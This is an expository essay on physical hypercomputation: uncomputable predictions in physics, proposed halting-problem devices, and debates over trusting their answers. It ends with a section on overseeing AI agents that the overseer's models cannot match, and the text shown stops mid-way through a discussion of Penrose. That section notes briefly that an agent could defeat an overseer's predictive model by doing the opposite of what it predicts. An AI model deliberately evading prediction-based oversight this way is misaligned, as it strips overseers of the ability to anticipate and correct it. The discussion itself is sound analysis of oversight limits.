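A computer with finite memory is weaker than a Turing machine, however long it runs. If it is deterministic, works in discrete steps and receives nothing from outside, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so its output is computable. By this argument, no sealed box of fixed size and energy could print all the halting bits.

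No such box could print all the digits of π either, because they never repeat. The bound therefore counts equally against a hypercomputer and an ordinary computer that runs forever. People who call a laptop a universal computer assume that memory can be added whenever it runs out, and a seller could make the same assumption about the aliens' box.

The bound is also a theoretical result. Borsten and Kim note that it depends on conjectures about quantum gravity, including one that rules out storing unlimited information in a region by using many different species of particle.

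Even if the bound is correct, limiting the number of states does not make the laws computable. Nielsen describes a particle whose spin is either up or down when measured along a given direction. A law of nature could rotate the spin through an angle whose binary digits are the halting bits. By repeatedly preparing the particle, letting it rotate and measuring it, an experimenter could estimate the angle more and more precisely, much as one can estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses. Nielsen did not consider this example physically interesting, because even the slightest disturbance from the surroundings would corrupt the angle's later digits.

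### Predictions that no algorithm can extract

Geroch and Hartle (1986), in *Computability and physical theories*, asked whether a theory could make definite predictions that no algorithm can work out. They called a number measurable if a finite set of instructions would let a technician, given unprepared raw materials and any allowed error, find the number by experiment to within that error. π is measurable, because the technician can make a metal disk on a lathe and divide its circumference by its diameter. The ratio of the lengths of two rods supplied in advance does not count as measurable, because whoever cut the rods could have chosen any ratio.

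Every computable number is measurable, because a technician can build a computer and run a program that computes the number. Geroch and Hartle argued that in familiar theories every measurable number is also computable, because a computer can solve the theories' equations numerically. They set aside constants that a theory leaves to experiment, such as the one that sets the strength of electromagnetism, because the theory doesn't specify a value that could be checked for computability.

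They found a possible exception in one approach to quantum gravity, which predicts the average value of a quantity by summing over all possible four-dimensional spaces. One way to do the sum is as follows:

1. Choose a number n and list all the ways to join n points into four-dimensional building blocks, much as triangles can make up a surface.
2. Discard any results that are not proper four-dimensional spaces, and keep only one version of each shape.
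3. Average the quantity over the remaining shapes and over all possible lengths of their edges.
4. Repeat with larger values of n and take the limit.

No program can carry out the second step for every n, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two such spaces have the same shape.

This does not prove that the predicted number is uncomputable, since a different method might work. Geroch and Hartle give the example of the sum of 3⁻ⁿ/L(n), where L(n) is the number of steps program n takes to halt, and programs that never halt add nothing. No program can determine L(n) for every n. But a program still running after 1,000 steps adds less than a thousandth of 3⁻ⁿ, so ignoring it causes only a small error. Raising the step limit shrinks that error, so the sum is computable. Geroch and Hartle add that the final theory might count duplicate shapes, or might not use a sum over shapes at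 all.

To explain how such a theory could be tested, they imagined one that predicts the number K, the sum of 3⁻ⁿ over every n for which program n halts. In base 3, the nth digit of K after the point is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. Suppose physicists establish that programs 1 and 3 halt and that programs 2 and 4 never do. K then begins 0.1010 in base 3, which puts it between about 0.3704 and 0.3765 in decimal. A reliable measurement of 0.39 would refute the theory. If the measurement were 0.373, it would agree with the theory so far, and the physicists could try to determine whether program 5 halts and run a more accurate experiment.

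Each new digit of an uncomputable prediction may require a new idea for proving that some program never halts, so prediction would never become routine. Geroch and Hartle considered this an inconvenience, "far from a disaster for physics". Case disagrees, arguing that a scientific law must supply its predictions by an algorithm, and asks whether anyone could otherwise obtain them "by magic".

Case also expects the behaviour of scientific communities to be computable, which would limit Geroch and Hartle's procedure. If a community of scientists could settle every digit of K without error, a program that simulated the community could compute K. So if Case is right, there must be some digit that the scientists cannot settle. They could still test the theory on the earlier digits, but more accurate measurements would not help because the scientists would have no prediction to compare them with.

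### A wave with an uncomputable solution

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions can turn a computable starting wave into an uncomputable one. Suppose that a wave starts at rest, that its height f(r) depends only on the distance r from a central point, and that waves travel one unit of distance per unit of time. At time 1, the height at the centre is

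f(1) + f′(1)

where f′ is the slope of the starting wave. The result depends on the slope as well as the height, and the slope of a computable function can be uncomputable.

A simplified version of such a starting wave uses the number K. For every program n that halts, let s be the number of steps it takes, and add the ripple

3⁻ⁿ × 2⁻ˢ × sin(2ˢ(r − 1))

The ripples of programs that run for more than k steps have a combined height below 2⁻ᵏ, so a computer can calculate the starting height to any accuracy by running enough programs for enough steps and ignoring those that have not halted. But at r = 1 each ripple has height 0 and slope 3⁻ⁿ, so the slopes add up to K. The height at the centre at time 1 is therefore K.

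One reply is that the result depends on how we represent functions. The starting wave is computable if an approximation only has to match its heights. If the approximation must also match its slopes, the starting wave is already uncomputable, so the equation does not introduce the uncomputability. Physicists have a reason to include the slopes, because a wave's energy depends on them. When we measure errors by their energy, a small error in the starting wave stays small, and computable starting waves have computable solutions.

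Pour-El and Richards proved a general theorem of this kind for processes that can magnify errors only by a limited factor. The mailing list post *non-computable waves* applies it to quantum mechanics, where a system's evolution between measurements does not magnify errors at all. The post tentatively concludes that a computable quantum state will stay computable until someone measures the system.

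Nobody could use the wave to find K, either. A program that halts after 300 steps contributes a ripple less than 10⁻⁹⁰ units high, but leaving it out could change an early digit of the answer. Since no computable function bounds how long the halting programs run, no instructions could specify how precisely a technician must shape the starting wave. Copeland and colleagues consider it an open question whether such starting conditions can occur in nature.

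### If every quantum observable could be measured

In quantum mechanics, an observable is a mathematical object that represents a quantity one might measure. The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in his textbook that, in theory, every observable can be measured. Nielsen showed what would follow if Dirac was right:

1. Take a light field that can contain any whole number of photons.
2. Define an observable that has the value 1 if the field contains x photons and program x halts when given x as its input, and 0 if that program never halts. This meets all the usual mathematical requirements for an observable.
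3. To find out whether program x halts on that input, prepare a field with exactly x photons and measure the observable. Quantum theory predicts the right answer with probability one.

An approximate measurement would also work, since repeating it would make the answer as reliable as needed. Nielsen made a similar argument about how systems change over time. The mathematics of quantum theory includes an evolution that turns x into an odd number if the program halts and an even number if it doesn't.

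Nielsen concluded that either nature can compute uncomputable functions or some of these observables and evolutions cannot be realised even in principle, and he conjectured the second. Ozawa (1998), in *Measurability and Computability*, replied with a new definition of measurement to finite precision. Under that definition, every observable can be measured in principle, yet quantum algorithms still compute only computable functions.

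The halting observable is weak evidence that nature contains a halting oracle, because we can define it without knowing how to build a device that measures it. An engineer could build a detector for up to a million photons from a table of which corresponding programs halt, but would first have to work out the entries in the table.

Nielsen also considered how physicists might recognise a natural process that solved the halting problem. They could run many programs for a long time and check that the process had predicted "halts" for every program that halted. After enough successes, they could propose, as a new law of physics, that the process computes the halting function. The stored table and the counting program would fit the same record, so the physicists would still need a reason to prefer their law.

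### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a material is the energy needed to raise it from its lowest energy level to the next one. A material is gapped if there is a definite next level, and gapless if the possible energies continue upwards from the lowest without a break. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every description of the forces between neighbouring particles, whether the material is gapped. They encoded the halting problem in the forces, so an algorithm that could always decide whether the material is gapped could also decide which programs halt.

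The theorem concerns an infinite two-dimensional lattice of atoms. A program can calculate the energy levels of any finite piece to any accuracy. As the piece grows, it may look gapless up to some enormous size and then turn out to be gapped. No computable function of the forces bounds the size at which this happens. An experimenter who measures larger and larger samples is therefore in the same position as someone who runs a program and waits for it to halt.

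Every laboratory sample is finite, so a program could in principle predict every reading. No reading could show that the material's behaviour was uncomputable, and nobody could use a sample as a halting oracle. The theorem challenges the super-bold version of the physical thesis but not the bold one.

*Computability in Quantum Mechanics* proposes that a prediction should count as measurable only if an experiment can test it within a bounded region of space and time chosen in advance. Without that restriction, uncomputable predictions are easy to find. For example, colliding billiard balls can act as a Turing machine, and no program can determine in general whether such a machine will ever halt.

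Other undecidable questions in quantum physics also have no limit on size or time. For example, Jens Eisert, Markus Müller and Christian Gogolin proved in 2012 that no algorithm can decide in general whether certain sequences of results from a repeated quantum measurement can never occur. The materials in the spectral gap proof are also highly artificial, and Cubitt and his colleagues left open whether the result extends to more natural ones.

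### The 2025 argument against a simulated universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that results like these show the universe cannot be a computer simulation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A purely algorithmic theory of quantum gravity would be a formal system with a finite list of axioms. Space and time would follow from the axioms by mechanical rules.
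2. By Gödel's theorem, such a system would leave some true statements unproved if it was consistent. Related theorems by Alfred Tarski and Gregory Chaitin show that it cannot define truth for its own statements and cannot settle statements above a certain complexity.
3. Some of these unprovable statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A complete theory must therefore include a standard of truth that no algorithm can capture, and nature must contain something that corresponds to it.
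5. Since a simulation is an algorithm, it would leave these truths out.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that this confuses proving facts about a process with carrying the process out. In the Game of Life, no algorithm can decide in general whether a pattern will ever settle down, but a computer can still run the game because it needs only the current pattern to work out the next one. Undecidability would rule out a simulation only if getting from one state of nature to the next required the answer to an undecidable question. The forum post *Computation Without a Simulator* adds that we should expect unprovable truths if the universe is a computation that nothing outside it is running.

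Redden's objection is convincing. Without a reason to think that nature uses the answers to undecidable questions, the argument would apply equally to the Game of Life, which people routinely simulate. Faizal and colleagues cite the spectral gap and similar results as evidence that something in nature is non-algorithmic, but those results are compatible with every finite sample behaving computably.

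### How far a theory can support the claim

Experiments alone could never show that a number is measurable in Geroch and Hartle's sense, because this would take an endless series of ever more accurate measurements. Without a theory, we could not even be sure that the readings would converge. A well-confirmed theory can provide the missing justification, which is why Ord considers theory the only real reason to trust a physical source of uncomputable bits.

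That support extends only as far as the support for the theory's idealisations. The lathe experiment gives π to any accuracy only if the metal is perfectly continuous. A real disk is made of atoms roughly a quarter of a nanometre wide, so the edge of a ten-centimetre disk is too blurred to determine more than about nine digits of π. The theory of continuous solids works very well for bridges and engines, but that is no reason to trust its prediction for the twentieth digit of the measured ratio.

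Any finite string of digits is computable, so whether a number is computable depends entirely on the digits nobody has measured. Suppose one theory predicts that a measurement will equal an uncomputable number K exactly, and a rival predicts K rounded to a hundred digits, which is computable. If nobody can measure more than twenty digits, the two theories fit every possible reading equally well.

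Physicists might still have other reasons to prefer the exact theory. Rounding might have side effects that experiments could rule out, such as making the speed of light depend slightly on its direction. The exact theory might also be simpler, but this would support its prediction about the hundred-and-first digit only if simplicity is a good guide that far beyond the data. Arguments for computability need similar support, because Gandy's minimum size and the Bekenstein bound also go beyond what anyone has measured directly.

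The scientists in Dai's story could apply this to the aliens' claim that some fundamental laws of physics are not computable. They could write down the aliens' theory and test every prediction they managed to derive from it, and so could a computable learner. If the theory explained ordinary experiments better than its computable rivals and also implied that the box works, the scientists would have some reason to trust answers from the box that they could not check. But if the box relied on a quantity being exact to a thousand digits, experiments accurate to twenty digits would give them little reason to believe it worked.

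## Proposed hypercomputers and what an observer would see

Researchers have designed several devices that would solve the halting problem if some physical theory held without limit. Redden notes that nobody has shown that any proposed hypercomputer is physically possible. The designs are still informative because each specifies what an observer would see and which part of physics would have to be exact for the answer to be right.

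Some critics have argued that the diagonal argument makes hypercomputers logically impossible. Ord and Kieu reply in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that a device could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs without contradiction, because a contradiction would arise only if it could also predict the behavior of machines of its own type.

### Machines that speed up without limit

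In 1927 the mathematician Hermann Weyl described a machine that takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for the next, an eighth for the one after that, and so on. It would complete infinitely many steps in one second. To solve the halting problem, it would run a program and switch on a lamp if the program halted. An observer who saw the lamp lit after one second would conclude that the program halts, and one who saw it dark would conclude that the program never halts.

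Such a machine needs unlimited speed. Light takes about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to cross a nanometre, so from the 59th step on, no signal could travel that far within a single step. A machine that kept shrinking could go a little further, but atoms limit how small its parts can be. The 144th step would be shorter than the Planck time, the scale at which physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail.

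Philosophers have also asked whether the lamp would have a definite state after one second. In 1954 James Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times, and argued that it could be neither on nor off at the end. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that it could be either on or off, because Thomson's description covers only the times before the end.

Vincent Müller's *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* turns this exchange into a dilemma. If nothing follows about the lamp's final state, the machine has no output. The designer must add a rule to give it one, such as that only the machine can change the display. But suppose the machine computes the digits of π and displays each one in place of the previous one. Under this rule, the display must show a digit at the end, and that would be the last digit of π, which does not exist.

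The lamp in the halting test changes at most once, so neither answer leads to a contradiction. Müller looked for a principle that would allow this lamp but exclude the π display, and found none that worked. One difficulty was that a dark lamp counts as output only if it is an effect of all infinitely many steps.

The problem seems to disappear if we assume only that a display keeps its last state once it has stopped changing. This determines the final state of the halting lamp but not that of the π display. The mathematical theory of infinite-time Turing machines, which Joel Hamkins and Andy Lewis published in 2000, is consistent and uses a rule with this effect. The physical objection is therefore stronger than the logical one, and it also affects what the observer can conclude from a dark lamp, because a machine that broke down at the 59th step would leave the lamp dark too.

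### A computer with an endless past

General relativity offers a way to fit an endless computation into a finite wait, because clocks on different paths through spacetime can record different amounts of time between the same events. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) defines a relativistic computer as one that relies on the structure of spacetime rather than on faster hardware.

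The spacetime has to contain a path that is endless by the computer's clock but lies entirely in the past of an event the observer can reach in finite time. Physicists call this a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, who published the idea in 1992. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* describes an artificial example by the philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton. They start with flat spacetime, remove one point, and stretch distances and times near the gap without limit. A computer heading for the missing point never gets there by its own clock, but an observer can reach an event that has the computer's whole journey in its past.

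In *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, Etesi and Németi propose a slowly rotating black hole as a more natural setting. Such a black hole has an outer horizon, which nothing can cross back out through, and an inner horizon inside it.

1. The observer and the computer start together outside the black hole. The computer stays in a circular orbit, runs the program, and sends a coded signal if the program halts.
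2. The observer falls in along a path that misses the ring-shaped singularity, and reaches the inner horizon after a finite time.
3. Any signal that the computer ever sends reaches the observer by then. If none has arrived, the observer concludes that the program never halts.

The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has about four million times the Sun's mass, and an observer would fall from its outer horizon to its inner one in less than two minutes. A black hole with no rotation or electric charge would not work, because the observer would hit the singularity before the later signals could arrive.

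Near the inner horizon, the observer may also receive radiation that did not come from the computer. Etesi and Németi therefore have the observer use a signal's arrival time to work out when the computer must have sent it, and so at which step the program halted. The observer can then run the program for that many steps to find out whether the signal was genuine. Even if the observer's clock is imprecise, there are only finitely many steps to check. This test cannot confirm that a program never halts, because the observer would also receive no signal if a meteorite had destroyed the computer. The computer could report regularly that it was still running, but infinitely many reports would then have to reach the observer before the observer reached the inner horizon.

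### Blueshift and unpredictability

Earman and Norton objected that the signals could kill the observer. As the observer falls towards the inner horizon, incoming light shifts to ever shorter wavelengths (blueshift) and its energy rises without limit. Even faint background radiation would become lethal. Etesi and Németi answer that the computer can calculate the blueshift of its own signals and compensate in advance. This would not protect the observer from starlight, which the computer does not control.

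The computer could gain only a little time by lowering the frequency of its signals to compensate for their growing energy on arrival. If the Milky Way's black hole spins at 90% of the maximum rate, the standard formula implies that this energy grows about 10²⁸-fold for each hour the computer waits before sending them. A flash of visible light sent after roughly an hour would arrive with more than the Planck energy, beyond which physicists do not expect general relativity to hold. Each tenfold reduction in the original frequency would delay this point by only about two minutes. The gaps between signals shrink by the same factor as their energy grows, so the observer would soon have to measure intervals far shorter than any physicist has measured.

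Another objection is that a Malament–Hogarth spacetime is not fully predictable. No complete description of the universe at one time determines everything that happens later, and the event at which the observer gets the answer is among those left undetermined. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) shows that, conversely, every spacetime with this kind of unpredictability is Malament–Hogarth in a slightly broader sense. Many physicists accept the strong cosmic censorship conjecture, which holds that realistic spacetimes are predictable and would therefore, if true, rule out relativistic hypercomputers in nature.

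### Quantum limits on relativistic computers

Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects prevent an infinite speed-up even where general relativity seems to allow one. A black hole slowly evaporates by emitting radiation, so it cannot provide an endless orbit unless something replaces the energy it loses. Surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature would keep it stable but expose the computer to occasional high-energy particles. If the computer can survive particles of energy up to E and the temperature is T, its expected lifetime grows exponentially with E/T but remains finite.

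Borsten and Kim cite a proposed principle of quantum gravity under which anything that tries to cross the inner horizon, including the observer, burns up. They also consider anti-de Sitter space, a universe with a negative cosmological constant, in which a computer could travel towards the boundary forever by its own clock. The computer's acceleration would expose it to a constant temperature, and on an endless journey it would almost certainly meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it.

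In flat space, they derive a limit on how much computing time an observer can gain by accelerating while the computer coasts. If the observer can survive temperatures up to T, and α is the computer's time divided by the observer's time τ, then

ln α ≤ πTτ

in units where the speed of light and the constants of Planck and Boltzmann are 1. At room temperature, this allows α to grow by a factor of e about 10¹⁴ times per second. Reaching that rate would require an acceleration nearly 10²² times that of gravity on Earth.

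The limit is enormous but finite, so the device would be an ordinary computer that runs each program for a fixed number of steps and answers "never halts" if the program is still running. Nobody on Earth could find an error in its answers by running programs. Borsten and Kim's argument relies on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity, and it does not cover observers who consist purely of information, such as a scanned mind sent as light.

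### Neural networks with exact weights

A neural network is a set of simple units that repeatedly add up signals from other units, each multiplied by a number called a weight. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that what a network with a fixed number of units can compute depends on its weights. If the weights are whole numbers, the network can do no more than a computer with a fixed amount of memory. If they are fractions, it can do anything a Turing machine can. If they can be any real numbers, then for any set of yes-or-no questions about finite inputs, some network can answer all of them, including whether a given program halts.

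The extra power comes from the digits of the weights. Suppose one weight is 0.1011…, where the nth digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. Multiplying the weight by ten moves the first digit in front of the decimal point, where the network can read and subtract it. Repeating this n times gives the answer for program n. An observer would see the network give the right answer for every program anyone managed to check.

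Somebody would first have to set the weight, and Davis objected that programming such a machine requires an uncomputable ingredient from the start. The output also provides no evidence that the weight is exact. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that only a number of digits proportional to n can affect the first n steps. A network with suitably rounded weights would therefore give the same output for those n steps, and an ordinary computer can simulate that network.

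Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even arbitrarily small amounts of typical analog noise remove the extra power, leaving these networks no more powerful than a computer with fixed, finite memory. Digital computers cope with noise because they can restore a slightly wrong voltage to the nearest permitted value. These networks cannot restore the later digits of a weight once noise has changed them, because the weight can have any value.

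### Measurement as an oracle

An uncomputable constant of nature, like the number K in Geroch and Hartle's example, might supply the digits without anyone having to set them. Ord noted in 2004 that such a constant could be useful even if nobody could fully define it. For example, its odd-numbered digits might encode which programs halt while its even-numbered digits follow no definable pattern.

Edwin Beggs, José Félix Costa and John Tucker have studied what an ordinary computer could do if it obtained digits from an experiment. In one of their examples, a sharp wedge points towards a cannon, and the height of the wedge's tip is the unknown number. The computer sets the cannon's height and fires a particle, which bounces upwards if the shot was above the tip and downwards if it was below. Each shot, aimed at the middle of the remaining range, gives one more binary digit of the number.

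With a perfectly sharp wedge, every shot takes about the same time. If the tip is slightly rounded, a particle that hits close to it bounces almost straight back and drifts up or down very slowly. The time before a detector registers the particle is inversely proportional to its distance from the exact tip, so each further digit takes about twice as long. If the first digit took a second, the first 30 would take 34 years and the first 60 about 37 billion years. Beggs, Costa and Tucker found the same exponential growth in measurement time in other experiments, including one that measures a mass through collisions, and conjectured that it applies to physical measurement in general.

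The exponential measurement time limits how fast the computer can get uncomputable information but does not make that information computable. In 2ⁿ seconds the computer could read about n digits, which would determine whether each of the first n programs halts. For large enough n, some of those programs halt only after far more than 2ⁿ steps, so measuring would give their answers sooner than running them would.

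Borsten and Kim suggest that measurement has a limit like the one on a computer's memory, so that the number of digits an apparatus can read is at most proportional to its size times its energy.

### Kieu's quantum procedure

Hilbert's tenth problem is to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. By 1970, Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich had proved that no program can do this. Ord (2004), in *hypercomputation, Kieu, and Calude*, objected to calling the problem simply "unsolvable", since the proof leaves open whether some physical process could solve it.

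Tien Kieu proposed such a process in the early 2000s. It uses one light field for each unknown in the equation, and the number of photons in the field stands for the unknown's value. The experimenter arranges the forces so that the system's energy is the square of the polynomial. For x² − 4 = 0, a field with 0, 1, 2 or 3 photons would have energy 16, 9, 0 or 25. The lowest energy is 0, at two photons, so 2 is a solution. For x² − 2 = 0, the energies would be 4, 1, 4 and 49. The lowest is 1, so there is no whole-number solution.

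To find the lowest-energy state, the experimenter starts with a simple system in its own lowest state and slowly changes the forces on it to the required ones. If the change is slow enough, quantum theory predicts the system will very probably end in the new lowest state. The experimenter then counts the photons and puts the numbers into the equation. If they solve it, ordinary arithmetic confirms the answer. If they do not, the equation has no solution, provided the system ended in its lowest state.

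Kieu proposed checking this by repeating the process ever more slowly until one set of photon counts appeared more than half the time, and taking that set as the lowest state. Warren Smith published small counterexamples in which a state other than the lowest appears more than half the time, so the check can fail. Andrew Hodges argued more generally that the scheme requires unlimited precision. The number of photons has no upper limit, and a tiny error in the forces can have a large effect when the number is large.

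Amit Hagar and Alex Korolev focused on how slowly Kieu's device must change. The required speed depends on the gap between the two lowest energies during the process, and the experimenter has no general way to know that gap in advance. With other proposed hypercomputers, they argued, people believe the device works because they believe the physical theory behind it, but anyone who believes quantum mechanics should conclude that Kieu's device cannot do its job.

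### A collision among a hundred particles

In the device sketched in *A Newtonian computing design* (Friedman, 2004), the user would convert a Turing machine with at most 100 instructions into starting positions and velocities for at most 100 particles that attract each other by gravity. Each position and velocity would only need to be accurate to within 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of a unit. If the machine halts, two particles would collide in less than one unit of time. If it never halts, no particles would collide for at least two units.

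The design depends on unproved theorems, and Friedman warned that the mathematics would be extremely difficult, if it could be done at all. Chow replied that if a program can simulate the particles accurately enough to predict whether they collide, the device does nothing that an ordinary computer could not, and that otherwise the user has to trust Newton's laws at scales nobody can measure. If the unit of length is a metre, the permitted error in position is about 10⁻³⁰ metres, roughly 10¹⁵ times smaller than a proton.

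Only finitely many machines have at most 100 instructions, so some ordinary program with a stored table also answers every question about them. Chow did not think this mattered much, because real computers also accept only inputs of limited size. A machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory is quite small, and nobody knows how to check an answer that it never halts. Chow thought the main difficulty was how the device would work internally, because every proposal so far seemed to need infinite precision or infinite extrapolation.

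| Device | Sign that a program halts or an equation has a solution | Sign that it does not | What must be true for the second sign to be reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating machine | The lamp is lit | The lamp is dark | The machine completed every step |
| Relativistic computer | A signal arrives | No signal arrives | The computer kept running forever |
| Network with exact weights | The digit is 1 | The digit is 0 | The weight is exact to that digit |
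| Measured constant | The digit is 1 | The digit is 0 | The constant has the predicted value to that digit |
| Kieu's procedure | The photon counts solve the equation | They do not | The system ended in its lowest state |
| Friedman's particles | A collision | No collision | Newton's laws hold at every distance involved |

### Whether an explanation adds to a good record

Chow and Ord debated in 2004 whether such conditions could ever be well enough supported. Chow imagined running a supposed halting device on a program that searches for a contradiction in set theory with a very strong extra axiom. If the output is that the program never halts, that result might be a reason to trust the axioms, a reason for people who already trusted the axioms to trust the device, or no evidence about either.

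Chow then proposed the Finite Verification Thesis, the thesis that a computation can give a special kind of certainty if and only if a finite experiment can check it. On this view, the important boundary is between the finite and the infinite, not between the computable and the uncomputable.

Ord saw no reason to accept the thesis. He asked whether Chow would still reject the machine's answers if people had used them for 1,000 years, the most powerful ordinary computers had found no errors, and a physical theory that had been stable for just as long explained how the machine worked.

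Chow replied that he would trust such a machine to some extent, but not in the way he trusts that 34 × 27 = 918. Someone who doubted set theory could say that the program does halt eventually and that the machine's wrong answer had therefore disproved the physical theory behind it, and no experiment could settle the dispute.

A Bayesian calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the theory. Suppose an observer thinks the axioms are equally likely to be consistent or inconsistent, is 99% sure that the device works on this question, and expects a broken device to give either answer with equal probability. After the answer "never halts", the observer should be 99.5% sure that the axioms are consistent. With only 50% confidence in the device on this question, the observer should be 75% sure. The sceptic's reply is always logically possible, but its probability varies. The conclusion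 therefore depends on whether a long record of correct answers to questions that people can check justifies 99% confidence on one that they cannot.

In a later message, Ord took up Friedman's proposal to test the device on questions whose answers were very hard to prove, such as whether a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem ever halts. He added that the test assumes some understanding of how the device works, because an unexplained box might contain a list of known theorems.

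Knowing the mechanism helps the observer rule out rival explanations that the answers alone cannot. An engineer who can inspect the device can see whether it contains a stored table or stops each program after a fixed number of steps. The mechanism also implies further predictions. In the black hole design, for example, the observer can check on many programs whether the arrival time of each signal matches the step at which the program halted.

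Aatu Koskensilta described a case in which the device, whenever it found that a general claim about whole numbers was false, would give a counterexample that an ordinary computer could check. If it refuted claims that nobody had been able to settle, and a well-tested theory explained why it worked, Koskensilta thought that worrying about the finite number of tests would be no more reasonable than it is in quantum physics. But a counterexample confirms only that one claim is false, so accepting the device's verdict that a claim is true would still depend on the theory.

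Chow answered that people believe a physical theory only within the range where they can test it. He distinguished interpolation, which applies a theory between tested conditions, from extrapolation, which applies it beyond them. If a computer works at 0, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, it will probably work at 30, but it would be rash to assume that it works at 120. Chow said that a hypercomputer might convince him if it relied only on interpolation, or on untested conditions that could be tested.

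### Trust in ordinary computers

People also trust ordinary computers on inputs too large to check by hand, such as two numbers with a million digits each that need multiplying. Ord thought the special difficulty with hypercomputers was that nobody can trace their calculations by hand, since ordinary computers share the limit of producing only a finite number of outputs.

Each step of the long multiplication is a small operation that people have tested many times, and a larger input only requires more of these operations. Anyone can repeat any part of the calculation or run all of it on a different type of machine. One quick partial check is that the remainders after division by 97 must agree, and a random error would pass it only about one time in 97.

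A harder question may subject a proposed hypercomputer's parts to conditions that easier questions haven't tested. In the black hole design, a program that halts after a minute produces a moderately blueshifted signal, while one that halts after a day would produce a signal far above the Planck energy. Seeing a million programs halt within a minute therefore supports the theory only up to the blueshift reached in that time.

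A claim that an ordinary computer could run forever with unlimited memory would raise a similar problem. Chow accepted this and remarked that a machine with infinite memory would be as significant a discovery as a hypercomputer. Users of ordinary computers don't need that claim, because every calculation they perform is finite, but the user of a hypercomputer does need a claim of this kind, since "never halts" is a statement about infinitely many steps.

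Ord pointed out that some of Chow's arguments seem to apply equally to random bit generators, which physicists trust because of the theory behind them. But a user of random bits usually needs them only to be unpredictable, and would not be harmed by a tiny departure from perfect randomness. By contrast, a tiny error in a constant whose digits encode the halting problem could make every digit beyond a certain point wrong.

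By March 2004, Chow had accepted that people could test a supposed oracle much as they test any other theory, by asking more and more questions with known answers. His remaining objection was that the proposed devices need their theories to hold "all the way out to infinity", which ordinary predictions do not require. Davis put the burden of proof on advocates of hypercomputers, but gave the black hole proposal as an example of an astounding development that could change the situation.

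## Overseeing an agent that none of the overseer's models can match

An overseer of an AI system or other agent would like to predict what the agent will do. One approach is to keep a set of models of the agent, compare their predictions with its behaviour, and rely on the models that do best. This fails if no model in the set can match the agent. The models would be unable to match an agent with a halting oracle, but the same would be true of many ordinary programs.

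### Why every model might fail

| Why no model matches | Example | What would give the overseer a matching model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is uncomputable | It consults a halting oracle | No program would match it forever |
| The agent is computable but too costly to simulate | It runs each program for a year before predicting whether it halts | More time or a faster computer |
| The overseer never considered the agent's program | It follows a simple rule that is not on the overseer's list | Adding the rule to the list |

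Suppose an agent correctly reports whether each of 1,000 programs halts, while every one of the overseer's models gets many of them wrong. The agent might have a halting oracle, might have run the programs for longer than the overseer can, or might use a shortcut that the overseer has never thought of. The record shows only that the overseer's set did not contain a matching model. A program with a stored table could have given the same answers quickly, so the record does not prove that the agent is uncomputable or that a matching model must be slow.

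A wider search can sometimes show why the overseer's models failed. If a search with a longer time limit finds a short program that fits the record, the earlier models probably failed because they had too little time to run. If it finds a quick program that nobody had tried, the overseer had left that program out. If it finds nothing, all three reasons remain possible.

Cognitive scientists face a similar task when they try to infer from a system's behaviour a process that could have produced it. Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *How hard is cognitive science?*, analysed an idealised version of this task and found that it can be intractable or even uncomputable. *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents* starts from the related point that agents with limited resources have no guarantee that the true theory is among those they consider. It examines when such agents can still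 reach sufficiently accurate beliefs.

Today's AI systems are programs that run on ordinary chips, so an overseer can rule out uncomputability from how they are built. Some systems choose their words using random numbers, which could make the output uncomputable if the numbers come from a physical source, but a program can still calculate the probabilities. When an overseer's models fail to match one of these systems, it is therefore because an accurate model would take too much computation or was left out.

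A developer who holds a complete copy of the system has a perfect model in principle. However, running the copy takes about as much computation as running the system itself, and the developer would have to know in advance exactly what situation the system will face. Models that need less computation may leave out whatever makes the system act as it does.

An agent that can run the overseer's model can also make itself unpredictable on purpose by doing the opposite of whatever the model predicts, just as the program D defeated the supposed solution to the halting problem. This takes only slightly more computing than running the model.

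### Penrose's claim about mathematicians

Uncomputability is harder to rule out for humans, because nobody fully understands how brains work. If Penrose (1990) was right that the brain's action is uncomputable, an overseer who modelled a mathematician with a set of programs could fail no matter how many programs it contained.

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem uses a statement, G(F), that one can construct from any suitable formal system F and that F cannot prove if F is sound. Penrose argued that anyone who accepts F as sound must also accept G(F), not that people can recognise every such statement as true. He held that the step from F's soundness to G(F) is as good as any other mathematical inference, even though F's rules don't include it. Since the same holds for every such system, he concluded that none of them contains all the insights available to mathematicians.

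The usual objection is that people may be unable to tell that the system describing their own reasoning is sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) asked what we should expect if a sound system F captured human reasoning. F could not prove G(F) or its own consistency, but it could prove that G(F) is true if F is consistent. Mathematicians seem to be in the same position, since they accept the conditional statement but may have no way of seeing that a system as complicated as a human brain is consistent.

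Penrose argued in a later book, *Shadows of the Mind*, that people would recognise F's axioms as true and its rules as valid. Chalmers replied that a program simulating a brain need not contain anything like simple axioms and rules. Logicians can convert such a program into an equivalent system of axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the program.

The same book contains another argument that does not require anyone to examine F:

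1. Suppose I know that F captures my reasoning.
2. I also know that my reasoning is sound. The system F′, which consists of F plus the statement "I am F", must therefore be sound too.
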